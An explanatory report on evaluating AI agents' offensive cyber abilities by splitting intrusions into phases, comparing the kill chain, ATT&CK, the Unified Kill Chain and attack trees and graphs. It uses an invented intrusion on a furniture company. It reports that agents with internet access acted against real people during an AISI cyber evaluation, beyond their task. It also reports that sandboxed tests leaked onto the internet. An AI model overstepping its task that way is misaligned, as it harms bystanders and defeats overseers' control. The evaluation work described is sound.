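# Breaking a cyber intrusion into parts to test what AI systems can do

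## What an intrusion consists of and why evaluators test its parts

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, including the preparation for it and what the intruder does once inside. Much of the work is ordinary computing, such as reading web pages and manuals, logging in to machines, searching folders and copying files. AI models can now do much of this, so their developers and concerned governments want to know how much of an intrusion a model could carry out and how much human help it would need. Most available tests cover only part of an intrusion, so the evaluators who design and run them have to infer from the results how a model would perform in a complete one.

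### An invented intrusion

An outsider wants the financial records of an imaginary office furniture company with about four hundred employees. For the first few days the outsider only reads the company's website, its job adverts (which mention the software its IT department runs), the public profiles of its staff, and whatever can be learned about its machines that are reachable from the internet. One of these machines is a server where dealers check their orders. The company has not updated it for a long time, and the outsider takes control of it through a known flaw. Security specialists call this a foothold, meaning an attacker's first working access to a machine inside the target network.

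The dealer server holds nothing worth stealing, but other machines in the company accept connections from it that they would refuse from the internet. The outsider learns which other machines exist and finds, in a forgotten settings file, the password to an account that the IT staff use for maintenance. That password gives access to a second machine, which leads to a third. Using access to one machine to gain access to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The third machine is in the accounts department and connects to the finance system, where the outsider finds invoices, bank details and payroll records, copies them out slowly enough that nobody notices, and leaves. In this final phase, called actions on objectives, the attacker steals, alters, encrypts or disrupts whatever the intrusion was for. A different attacker might have locked the records and demanded money.

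The story above includes only the steps that worked. The outsider probably also searched two or three other servers without finding anything useful and tried a password that had expired. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes the same pattern in penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a client's systems to find their weaknesses. Testers search widely, follow one promising path in depth, and keep deciding which paths to pursue and when to give one up. These decisions are a large part of the job and are not confined to any one phase.

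A phase is a stage of an intrusion with its own purpose, though people divide intrusions into phases differently. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses four: reconnaissance, exploitation of web-facing systems, "post exploitation" inside the network, and reporting. Reporting is the write-up that a hired tester gives a client, which a criminal intruder doesn't need. Established phase models, such as the kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK, divide intrusions at different points. However an intrusion is divided, each phase requires somewhat different abilities, and an ability that an evaluator can test on its own is a sub-capability.

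### The tests

Evaluators usually test an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools so that it can act, read the results and act again. In this field the main tool is a command line. Evaluators often switch off the safeguards that would make a publicly available model refuse such tasks, because they want to measure what the model can do. The resulting score does not describe what an ordinary customer could get from the product.

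The simplest kind of test is an isolated task, which tests one skill on its own. Many isolated tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the work of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains how they work. A vulnerable server holds a string of characters, called the flag. The agent has to exploit the vulnerability to read the flag, and a program grades the attempt by checking whether the string matches. Hundreds of people may already have tried a public challenge, which gives evaluators a ready-made human standard. However, competitors post their solutions online, so the solutions may be in a model's training data.

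An isolated task can be a puzzle, but it can also be a single phase of a realistic intrusion, with the machine prepared as though every earlier phase had succeeded. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes a test set of 13 environments in which the agent starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and has to gain fuller control of it. For the furniture company, the equivalent would be to give the agent the maintenance password and test only whether it can get from there to the finance system.

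A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent can safely attempt a multi-step intrusion. One well-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections of a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

On a range, evaluators can measure end-to-end success, which means reaching the final objective of a multi-step test in one run, from the test's stated starting point. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), described ranges as attack chains that begin "at the point of initial network access". Ghanem explains that there are many ways to get in, and AISI was more interested in what an agent does next. Designers also choose the final objective.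 Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that in Zero Energy, a range AISI introduced in December 2026, the agent's goal was administrative control of the Windows machines in a fictional company's research department. The agent did not have to steal anything. Under the same rules, an agent attacking the furniture company could score a complete success without spending days reading at the beginning or copying records at the end.

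### Reasons for testing the parts

Simulating a whole intrusion is expensive, and most of the expense is in building the range. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and AISI had help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Ghanem describes a CTF challenge as at best a handful of small linked containers, all visible to one another. A good range needs firewalls between its parts, several operating systems, working security monitoring, and consistent clues, so that a document on one machine gives accurate information about another. Most people who know how to build one are busy defending real networks. Running the range is cheap by comparison. AISI put the price of one long attempt at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's models.

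Automation may lower the cost of building ranges. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a system that joins existing single-vulnerability environments into multi-step networks. The system produced 1,148 networks from 287 attack chains. These networks are linear chains in containers, however, and Ghanem had warned a year earlier that generated ranges tend to lack the coherent trail of clues that makes hand-built ones realistic.

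Realistic tests also carry safety risks. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, going well beyond their assigned task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the tests' design. Small tasks should be easier to isolate, but isolation can still fail. OpenAI disclosed that a testing firm's CTF-style evaluations, which were supposed to run offline, had reached the public internet because of a configuration mistake.

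Because ranges cost so much, evaluators have few of them, which limits how well they can compare models. AISI has 96 narrow tasks at several levels of difficulty and treats comparisons from its much smaller set of ranges as weaker evidence. Ghanem also mentions that AISI often gets only a short time with a new model before its release, and small, automatically graded tasks are well suited to that schedule.

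Cost matters more because a failed run on a range gives evaluators little information when only the fail is recorded. Suppose an agent attacks a simulated copy of the furniture company and does not get the records. It may never have noticed the dealer server, it may have spent hours inside without finding the password, or it may have reached the finance system and run out of budget. All three score zero. The run also provides no evidence about the phases after the one where the agent stopped. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) centres its analysis on this problem, examining whether the agent ever reached the point where it could use the ability the task was meant to measure. Most published tests do not record whether it did. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reviewed 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that 11 relied on pass-or-fail measures, while four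 gave credit for partial progress.

One remedy is to mark checkpoints along the way. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) breaks each challenge into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as identifying a service or recovering a password, and adds up the ones the agent passed. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) also assigns each milestone to a phase, so that evaluators can compare failures on different tasks. People have to write and label these checkpoints, which work best where there is one known route to the goal. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route, so evaluators could not simply take a list of checkpoints from its design. Even knowing exactly where an agent stopped may not explain why. AISI notes that when a run stalls on one of its own ranges, evaluators can't tell from the run whether the agent lacked the skill for that step or could not keep a long plan going. Testing the same step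 as an isolated task is one way to find out, which is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

Scores for the parts may also give early warning. An intrusion fails if any indispensable part fails, so the score for the whole can stay at zero for years while the agent improves at nearly everything. The parts' scores rise sooner. Early warning matters to AI developers because many have published rules that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of capability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) examines how such rules apply to cyberattacks. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several members use graded levels so that they can act well before the risk becomes intolerable.

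Liu and colleagues argue that new risks are hard to see early because public tests isolate single skills, which is the reverse of the early-warning argument. They have a point if the last ability a model lacks is joining the steps together, since its score on every part could already be high by then. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) also quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months", and a test can't give early warning once every model scores near the maximum. For some networks it is already too late for early warning, because models now complete certain ranges from start to finish, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records. The early-warning argument now applies mainly to targets with better defences than those ranges have.

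Evaluators also test the parts because an attacker may want AI's help with only one of them. Someone who could manage everything at the furniture company except breaking into the dealer server might get that help from an agent that fails every complete range. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' rules mostly address two concerns, AI that carries out a whole attack by itself and AI that helps a non-expert past an obstacle. Tests of the parts are directly relevant to the second concern.

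Testing the parts also helps defenders decide where to spend money. The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company cannot tell what to buy or change from a high score on a reverse-engineering challenge (working out what a program does without its source code). It is more useful to know that a particular phase is becoming easier for attackers. If AI makes the early reading easier, the furniture company should expect attention from people who would once have thought it too small to bother with, and should take its old server off the internet. If AI mainly speeds up the search for passwords inside the network, the company would do better to remove passwords from its settings files and restrict the maintenance account.

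### Who does the testing

AI developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, test their own models for cyber capabilities. Government institutes also test them, including AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. CAISI reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Specialist firms sell evaluations to the developers, and one of these firms, Irregular, works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests: well-scoped "atomic" challenges, scenarios that an agent must complete from end to end, and attacks on real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. University groups, such as Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, build many of the tests that anyone can download.

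### Three questions about the parts

A list of phases drawn up for human attackers, or for hired testers who finish with a report, may divide an intrusion in the wrong places for an AI agent. It may also leave out abilities needed throughout the intrusion, such as knowing when to abandon a path.

Scores on the parts may not predict performance on a whole intrusion. Even the hardest CTF challenges "only test specific skills in isolation", as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* puts it, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* adds that a prepared starting point is idealised and cuts off the information that an attacker carries from one stage to the next. For example, the outsider at the furniture company might recognise the maintenance account because a job advert they read a week earlier named the software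 it belongs to. An agent that receives the password at the start of an isolated task has not seen that advert. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* tries to avoid this problem by measuring each capability separately but inside a realistic operation.

Evaluations often leave out some parts of an intrusion. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, found that existing evaluations often overlooked evasion, which is hiding from the defenders, and persistence, which is keeping access for a long time. AISI's ranges, when Ghanem described them, did not test whether an agent could trick an employee. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but according to Zorz it lacks a security team watching the network, anyone to respond to an alarm, real users, and the cloud login services on which most organisations now depend.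 At the furniture company, an IT employee who wondered why the maintenance account was active at three in the morning could have ended the intrusion.

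## Choosing a list of phases: the kill chain, ATT&amp;CK and the Unified Kill Chain

Evaluators usually use an existing list of phases. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers often use Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain to describe how an attack progresses, and MITRE ATT&CK to describe the attacker's tactics and techniques. The Unified Kill Chain combines the two. The creators of these lists wanted to protect networks, and an evaluator who uses one also adopts their choices about where each phase begins and ends.

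### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

The phrase "kill chain" comes from American military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to intrusions. All three worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and they were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal military and commercial secrets. Their kill chain has seven phases:

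1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) with a remote-control program and packs both into something deliverable, often a PDF or an Office document.
3. **Delivery.** The package reaches the target. From 2004 to 2010 Lockheed Martin's team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
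4. **Exploitation.** The attacker's code runs, either through a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
5. **Installation.** The code installs a backdoor, so that the attacker can keep getting in.
6. **Command and control.** The compromised machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now operate it by hand.
7. **Actions on objectives.** In this final phase the attacker usually copies data out.

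The attacker must complete every phase in order, so Hutchins and colleagues concluded that the defender has to block only one of them to stop the intrusion. They added that attackers who keep coming back tend to reuse their tools, which gives the defender more chances to recognise them.

Their evidence is a case from March 2009. On 3 March, five people received an email about an aerospace conference with a malicious PDF attached, and a similar email followed the next day. A third email, with the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup", arrived on 23 March from a new sender and went to new recipients. Its PowerPoint attachment exploited a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the attacker had kept the same backdoor, the same method of encrypting it and an internet address from the second attempt. Lockheed Martin's team recognised the overlap and blocked the attack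 seven weeks before Microsoft released a patch for the flaw.

This is one company's account of its own success against an attacker who reused a lot across three attempts. None of the attempts reached the seventh phase, so the case doesn't show what would have happened there.

The early-warning argument for testing the parts also assumes that one failed phase stops the attack. That is true only if the agent works alone and the target has a single way in.

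### MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation. It grew out of experiments in which MITRE's staff imitated known attackers on part of its own network while colleagues tried to detect them. The experiments began with the attacker already inside, so the first public version, in 2015, dealt mainly with behaviour after the break-in, where Lockheed Martin's list has the least detail. MITRE later added what attackers do to prepare.

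The catalogue has several levels. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique as the "how". For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic, and extracting them from an operating system that stores them is a technique. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. A procedure is the exact way a real attacker carried out a technique, including the tools used.

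MITRE treats tactics as tags, and one technique can carry several, as Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK*, a paper on the catalogue's design. For example, scheduling a program to run at a fixed time can help an attacker keep access, and some forms of it also give the attacker higher permissions. Deleting files can fall under either of two tactics, depending on whether the attacker wants to remove traces or destroy the victim's data.

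MITRE released the current version of ATT&CK, version 20, on 13 October 2026. For company networks, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Phones and industrial control systems have their own lists. The 15 tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact. Resource Development means preparing tools, accounts and servers for the attack, Execution means running malicious code, and Impact covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data.

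Strom and colleagues expected the tactics to stay fairly stable because attackers' goals seldom change, but MITRE has revised the list since 2015, when it had only nine. MITRE separated Collection from Exfiltration, and in 2019 it added Impact because the catalogue had focused on theft and had no tactic for ransomware or sabotage. In April 2026 it split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding among normal activity, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking security tools.

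MITRE bases most of ATT&CK on published reports of real incidents, which keeps out attacks that work only in theory. It also means the catalogue lags behind events, and Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. Version 20 adds techniques that involve AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. But if an AI agent found an unusual technique, ATT&CK would probably not list it until someone had caught an attacker using it and published the details.

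### The Unified Kill Chain

Pols designed the Unified Kill Chain to analyse and compare attacks in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Of the two older frameworks, Lockheed Martin's kill chain puts its phases in order but has only one for nearly everything that happens inside the network, while ATT&CK describes that activity in detail but doesn't put its tactics in order. Pols arranged phases from both into a typical sequence and added some of his own.

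The current model has 18 phases in three groups:

- **In** covers getting a foothold: reconnaissance, resource development, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defense evasion, and command and control.
- **Through** covers spreading inside the network: pivoting, discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access and lateral movement.
- **Out** covers the end of the attack: collection, exfiltration, impact and objectives.

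Neither of the older lists has a separate phase for social engineering (manipulating people), pivoting or objectives. Pivoting means sending traffic through a machine the attacker already controls to reach others that can't be accessed directly from outside. Objectives are the attack's wider purpose, such as making money or gaining a political advantage. In Pols's list, attackers can skip phases, repeat them or take them in a different order.

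### The furniture company in all three

The table below shows where the steps of the furniture company intrusion fall in each framework. It includes two steps missing from the story: preparing a way to exploit the dealer server's flaw, and keeping control of the server afterwards.

| What the outsider does | Kill chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the website, job adverts and staff profiles, and looks for machines reachable from the internet | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
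| Prepares a way to exploit the known flaw | Weaponization | Resource Development | Resource development |
| Takes control of the dealer server | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution | Delivery, exploitation |
| Keeps that access and directs the server from outside | Installation, command and control | Persistence, Command and Control | Persistence, command and control |
| Goes through the dealer server to reach machines closed to the internet | Actions on objectives | Command and Control | Pivoting |
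| Learns which other machines exist | Actions on objectives | Discovery | Discovery |
| Finds the maintenance password in a settings file | Actions on objectives | Credential Access | Credential access |
| Logs in to the second machine, then the third | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | Lateral movement |
| Gathers invoices, bank details and payroll records | Actions on objectives | Collection | Collection |
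| Copies them out slowly so that nobody notices | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration, Stealth | Exfiltration, defense evasion |
| Has the records the outsider wanted | Actions on objectives | No tactic | Objectives |
| In the other version, locks the records and demands money | Actions on objectives | Impact | Impact, objectives |

The kill chain has six phases for the first four rows and one for the other eight. Hutchins and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted defenders to stop attackers before the break-in. They placed lateral movement under actions on objectives. This is awkward for an evaluator, because a set of tests with one score per phase would include six scores for getting into the dealer server and only one for everything from there to the payroll records. AISI's ranges start at about the point where the outsider has the dealer server, so most of the 32 steps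 in The Last Ones would share one label.

The early phases fit badly too, because Lockheed Martin designed them around a malicious file sent to an employee. The outsider instead attacked a neglected server directly. With a stolen password the outsider could have skipped several phases, and a dishonest employee could skip even more. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes the security specialist Patrick Reidy as saying that the kill chain "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". The same problem affects tests with a prepared starting point. An agent that begins with the maintenance password is in much the same position as a dishonest member of the IT staff, and the first six phases don't describe anything it has to do.

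ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain agree closely on the middle rows. They differ on pivoting, which ATT&CK includes among its Command and Control techniques, and on the attacker's final purpose, which ATT&CK leaves out. None of the three lists has a phase for the outsider's decision to abandon a dead end and look elsewhere, although searching a useless server still counts as discovery and trying an expired password still counts as attempted lateral movement.

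### From a phase to something an evaluator can test

A phase such as persistence names a purpose, which evaluators have to turn into a task before they can test it. The task needs a starting situation, a definite job and a way to check whether the agent did it. One persistence task might be to keep access to a practice machine after it restarts, which requires knowing how the operating system starts its programs. Another might require knowing how a cloud service manages its accounts. An agent could pass one and fail the other, so a single score for persistence would depend on which task the evaluators chose.

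One skill can also serve several phases. The outsider read job adverts during reconnaissance, lists of machines during discovery, a settings file while looking for passwords, and invoices during collection. Much of the work in each case was finding the useful line in a lot of dull text. If a new model is better at this, its scores may rise in all four phases. On a chart with one bar per phase, that would look like broad progress in hacking, when only one general ability had improved. An agent might also fail in all four phases for a single reason, such as losing track of long documents.

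Some boundaries between phases exist because they help defenders. Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE separated Collection from Exfiltration partly because defenders can detect the two in different places. An agent with access to the finance system may gather the invoices and send them out in the same way, by copying files. Evaluators can observe weaponization more easily than defenders can. Attackers do this work on their own machines, so Lockheed Martin's analysts had to reconstruct it from the files that arrived, but an evaluator can give the job to an agent and watch every step.

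The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider explicitly mapping their threat models (descriptions of who might attack, and how) to their evaluations. For example, it suggests a company could relate the feasibility of an attack to its model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Programming ability probably helps with exploitation and much else in an intrusion, but the test isn't tied to any phase, so the score doesn't show where that ability would make a difference.

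It therefore makes sense to record both the skill each test requires and the phases in which an attacker would use that skill. The four reading tasks would then appear under four phases but share one skill, which would show why their scores rose together. Skills that belong to no phase, such as knowing when to abandon a path, would also get an entry. Otherwise evaluators may overlook them, since people tend to look for what is on their list. Muller (2024) argues in *Cybersecurity in practice* that the kill chain has shaped both the daily work of security staff and their idea of what a threat is. The kill chain could easily influence people who design tests in the same way.

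### Whether the order matters

Real intrusions do not follow a fixed sequence of phases. The outsider looked around from the dealer server, found a password, moved to a second machine and then had to look around again. MITRE states that ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and may not all occur in one intrusion, because attackers' goals change as they go. A critic could reasonably say that evaluators who arrange their tests in order, from reconnaissance to actions on objectives, are testing an idealised intrusion.

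The criticism describes intrusions correctly, but a rough order still helps to find gaps. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has the seven phases along one side and three intrusion attempts over seven months along the other. They mark each point where the defenders could detect or block something, and the empty cells show where to improve next. Evaluators can draw the same grid with tests in place of defences.

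Even an unordered list would expose a phase with no tests, but putting the tests in order also makes gaps between phases easy to see. Each phase has to give the attacker something the next one needs, such as a foothold, a password or access to a particular machine. Suppose one test ends when the agent controls the dealer server, and the next begins with the agent already holding the maintenance password. Even if both tests are good, nobody has checked whether the agent can find the password.

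A rough order of phases does not show which phases an attacker could skip or how many routes lead to the finance system. Answering those questions requires a model with branches and loops, such as an attack graph.

### Which framework to use

Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a course page for students of digital forensics, recommends using the kill chain to describe the overall course of an attack and ATT&CK to label each technique. This division also works for evaluators. The kill chain has only seven phases, so it is easy to explain to a company's board or a minister, and it still shows roughly where AI might help an attacker. Google DeepMind's researchers started from it when they examined which phases require the most resources from attackers. However, the kill chain is a poor choice for organising tests of what happens after the break-in.

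ATT&CK is better for labelling individual tasks, because reports of real incidents use the same labels and evaluators can compare their tasks with those incidents. It is less suitable as a checklist. Strom and colleagues warn defenders that covering every technique is unrealistic, and that one technique may have many procedures, not all of them known. Evaluators have the same problem when they count the techniques their tests include.

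The Unified Kill Chain is the best starting point of the three for planning a set of tests that runs from reconnaissance to data theft. It has enough phases inside the network to separate finding a password from using it, and its order shows where one phase leads into the next. However, it doesn't automatically follow ATT&CK's changes, and it still treats defense evasion as one phase. Evaluators who also use ATT&CK's labels should record the ATT&CK version with every result. A task labelled Defense Evasion in 2025 might now belong under Stealth or Defense Impairment, and the old label alone isn't enough to decide which.

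## Mapping dependencies with attack trees and attack graphs

Attack trees and attack graphs show the routes and dependencies that a list of phases leaves out. *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) describes the same gap for defenders, who often have a list of the techniques an intruder used but no account of what enabled each one. Security specialists designed attack trees and attack graphs to find weak points in a system, long before AI agents existed, and evaluators can use them to decide which tasks to set and how to combine the scores.

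### Attack trees

Schneier (1999) explains the method in *Attack Trees* using the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root of the tree. Below it are four ways to do so: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it will be easy to open later. Some of these branch again. For example, an attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner.

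In an attack tree, an attacker needs to complete only one branch of an OR node but every branch of an AND node. For example, learning a safe's combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

Once the tree is complete, the analyst gives each of the lowest nodes a value and uses these to calculate the values of the nodes above. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its branches and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the safe's combination. If the safe's owner paid that person more, so that the bribe rose to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would be to threaten the person, which costs $60,000.

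Schneier mentions probability of success as another possible value but gives no rule for calculating a node's probability from those of its children. At an AND node, the evaluator can multiply conditional success rates, each of which is the share of runs reaching a step that complete it. At an OR node, the rule depends on how many routes the attacker can try. An attacker who has time for only one route and knows each route's success rate can choose the best and succeed at that rate. If the attacker can try them all and the routes are independent, the probability that the attempt fails is the product of the routes' failure rates.

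### Two routes to the same records

Suppose an agent has two ways to get the furniture company's financial records. The probabilities are invented.

- Get the financial records (OR)
  - Route A (AND)
    - Take control of the dealer server: 0.9
    - Find the maintenance password there and use it to reach the records: 0.5
  - Route B (AND)
    - Trick an employee in accounts into revealing a password: 0.6
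    - Use that employee's account to reach the records: 0.6

Route A succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and route B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the routes are independent and the agent can try both, they both fail with probability 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.352, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.648. An evaluator who tested only route A would report 0.45, understating the agent's chance of getting the records by almost a third. Evaluators can easily leave out a route, since many ranges have no employees to trick.

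Now suppose the employee's account can't open the finance system and gives the agent only a foothold. On either route, the agent then has to find the same maintenance password in the same kind of settings file, and we assume that if it overlooks the password once, it will overlook it again. Route B's total stays at 0.36 if the trick works with probability 0.72. The agent gets at least one foothold with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.28) = 0.972 and then finds the password with probability 0.5, so it gets the records with probability 0.972 × 0.5 = 0.486.

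| Arrangement | Route A | Route B | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared step | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.648 |
| Both need the step with probability 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36 | 0.486 |
| Both need the step with probability 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.63 |

Each route has the same success rate in all three rows, so an evaluator who knew only those two rates could not tell the rows apart. The second route adds less than four percentage points when the routes share their hardest step, so testing route A alone gives nearly the right answer, but it adds 18 points when they share an easy step.

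Routes can also depend on each other without sharing a step. If the agent sets off an alarm while attacking the dealer server, the staff may be warned about suspicious calls before it tries route B.

Attack trees handle shared steps awkwardly because a shared step appears once under each route. Passing probabilities up the tree in the usual way then treats the two copies as separate events and gives 0.648 instead of the correct 0.486. In an attack graph, the step can appear once, with both routes leading into it.

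### Attack graphs

*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints a 2002 paper by Sheyner and colleagues on building attack graphs automatically. Each node in these graphs is a state of the whole network, including which machines can connect to each other, what flaws they have and what access the attacker has on each. Each arrow is an action that turns one state into another. An attack is a path from the starting state to one where the attacker has reached the goal.

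Every action has preconditions and effects, and both can concern the attacker or the network. For example, to log in to the furniture company's second machine, the outsider must control the dealer server and know the maintenance password. The network must also allow the connection, and the account must still work. The effect is access to the second machine. Some actions also change the network, for example by making one machine trust another.

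Sheyner and colleagues built their graphs with a model checker, a program that engineers use to check whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. They gave it a description of a network and the claim that an intruder could never take full control of the database machine undetected. A model checker normally returns one counterexample when a claim is false. They modified theirs to return all of them, so the graph contained every successful attack possible in the model and left out states from which the intruder could not reach the goal.

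Their example had two machines behind a firewall, a monitor for traffic from outside, and four possible actions. Three of the actions were indispensable. Without the fourth, the intruder could still take over the database machine but would set off an alarm. Evaluators have good reason to test indispensable actions first, because an intruder who fails at one of them has no other route to the goal.

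Sheyner and colleagues also calculated the intruder's chance of success, using detection rates they chose arbitrarily. The intruder had a 0.2 probability of taking over the database machine unnoticed, which a second monitor between the two machines would have reduced to 0.025. The calculation assumes the intruder always picks the best next step, which an AI agent may not do. If an evaluator repeats the calculation with an agent's measured success rates and the agent does worse than predicted on the complete network, this may be partly because it chose a poor route.

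Graphs of whole states grow very quickly. The small example had 101 reachable states and took about five seconds to analyse. After Sheyner and colleagues added two machines, four actions, several flaws and more flexible firewall settings, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows and took two hours to build.

MulVAL, a tool by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), avoided much of this growth by recording separate facts instead of whole states, such as that a machine has a certain flaw or that the attacker can reach that machine. Rules then derive new facts from old ones. One rule is that an attacker who can reach a network service with a remotely exploitable flaw of the right kind can run programs on its machine. MulVAL had 24 rules and applied them to find everything an attacker could eventually access. In one example, the attacker takes over a web server and uses it to take over a file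 server, which stores programs that the office workstations run. The attacker alters one of these programs, and when an employee runs it, the attacker can read a confidential project plan on the workstation.

MulVAL analysed an artificial network of 2,000 similar machines in 15.8 seconds. It is fast because it assumes that gaining access never makes a later step harder, so a fact stays true once the tool has derived it, and the order of the attacker's actions doesn't matter. This assumption can be false for an agent on a range with working defences. A bad attempt might crash the dealer server or lock the maintenance account, closing a route that was open an hour earlier.

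### Turning the graph into tests

Each action in a graph can become a test task. The network's preconditions give the task's starting state, the attacker's preconditions are what the agent receives, and the effect is what the evaluator checks. For the outsider's original route, the tasks might look like this:

| Action | Starting state of the network | What the agent receives | What the evaluator checks |
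|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of the dealer server | The server runs outdated software and is reachable from the internet | The server's address | The agent can read a file that only someone in control of the server could read |
| Find the maintenance password | The password is in a settings file on the server | Control of the server | The password works |
| Log in to the second machine | The machine accepts the maintenance account from the server | Control of the server and the password | The second machine has recorded the login |
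| Move to the accounts machine | The machine accepts connections from the second one | Access to the second machine | The agent can read a file stored only on the accounts machine |
| Copy out the records | The accounts machine can open the finance system | Access to the accounts machine | The copy outside the network matches the original |

The agent's output from one task becomes part of its input to the next, so no step between two tests goes unchecked. Evaluators could also give the agent notes from earlier steps, such as the text of the job advert, to supply information that a prepared starting point would leave out.

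Attack Flow, a language for drawing intrusions maintained by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, uses arrows in the same way. According to the Center, an arrow between two actions means that the second can't happen until the first succeeds. The language also has AND and OR operators, and branches for what the attacker does after a failure. In one example, an attacker who fails to steal a password with a targeted email tries common passwords on many accounts instead. MITRE offers Attack Flow to defenders and doesn't present it as a way to test AI, but an evaluator could use the diagrams of well-known attacks in its library to choose tasks that real attackers had to complete in a particular order. Version 4, released in July 2026, can also draft a diagram from a written incident report, though an analyst has to check the draft.

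Programs can also use preconditions and effects to generate practice networks. In *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*, Skandylas and Asplund (2026) list what an attacker needs before trying to exploit each flaw and what the attacker gains by succeeding. Their program places obstacles in the network as a video game places locked doors and keys, and they have published 100,000 sample networks for training people and software agents. Matching descriptions do not guarantee that an attack will work. *RangeFactory*, which chains vulnerabilities similarly, could complete only 120 of 200 chains whose descriptions matched. In *ScenarioForge* (2026), a language model proposes an exercise, and an ordinary program then works out which available components can implement it, because some attack steps may be incompatible.

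### Scoring AI agents against a graph

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) used attack graphs to build and score tests. Its benchmark, MHBench, has 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. For 30 of them, a program laid out the network, chose the attacker's goals, generated paths to those goals, and assigned a flaw or misconfiguration to each step that needed one. Another program then checked that every goal had a valid path.

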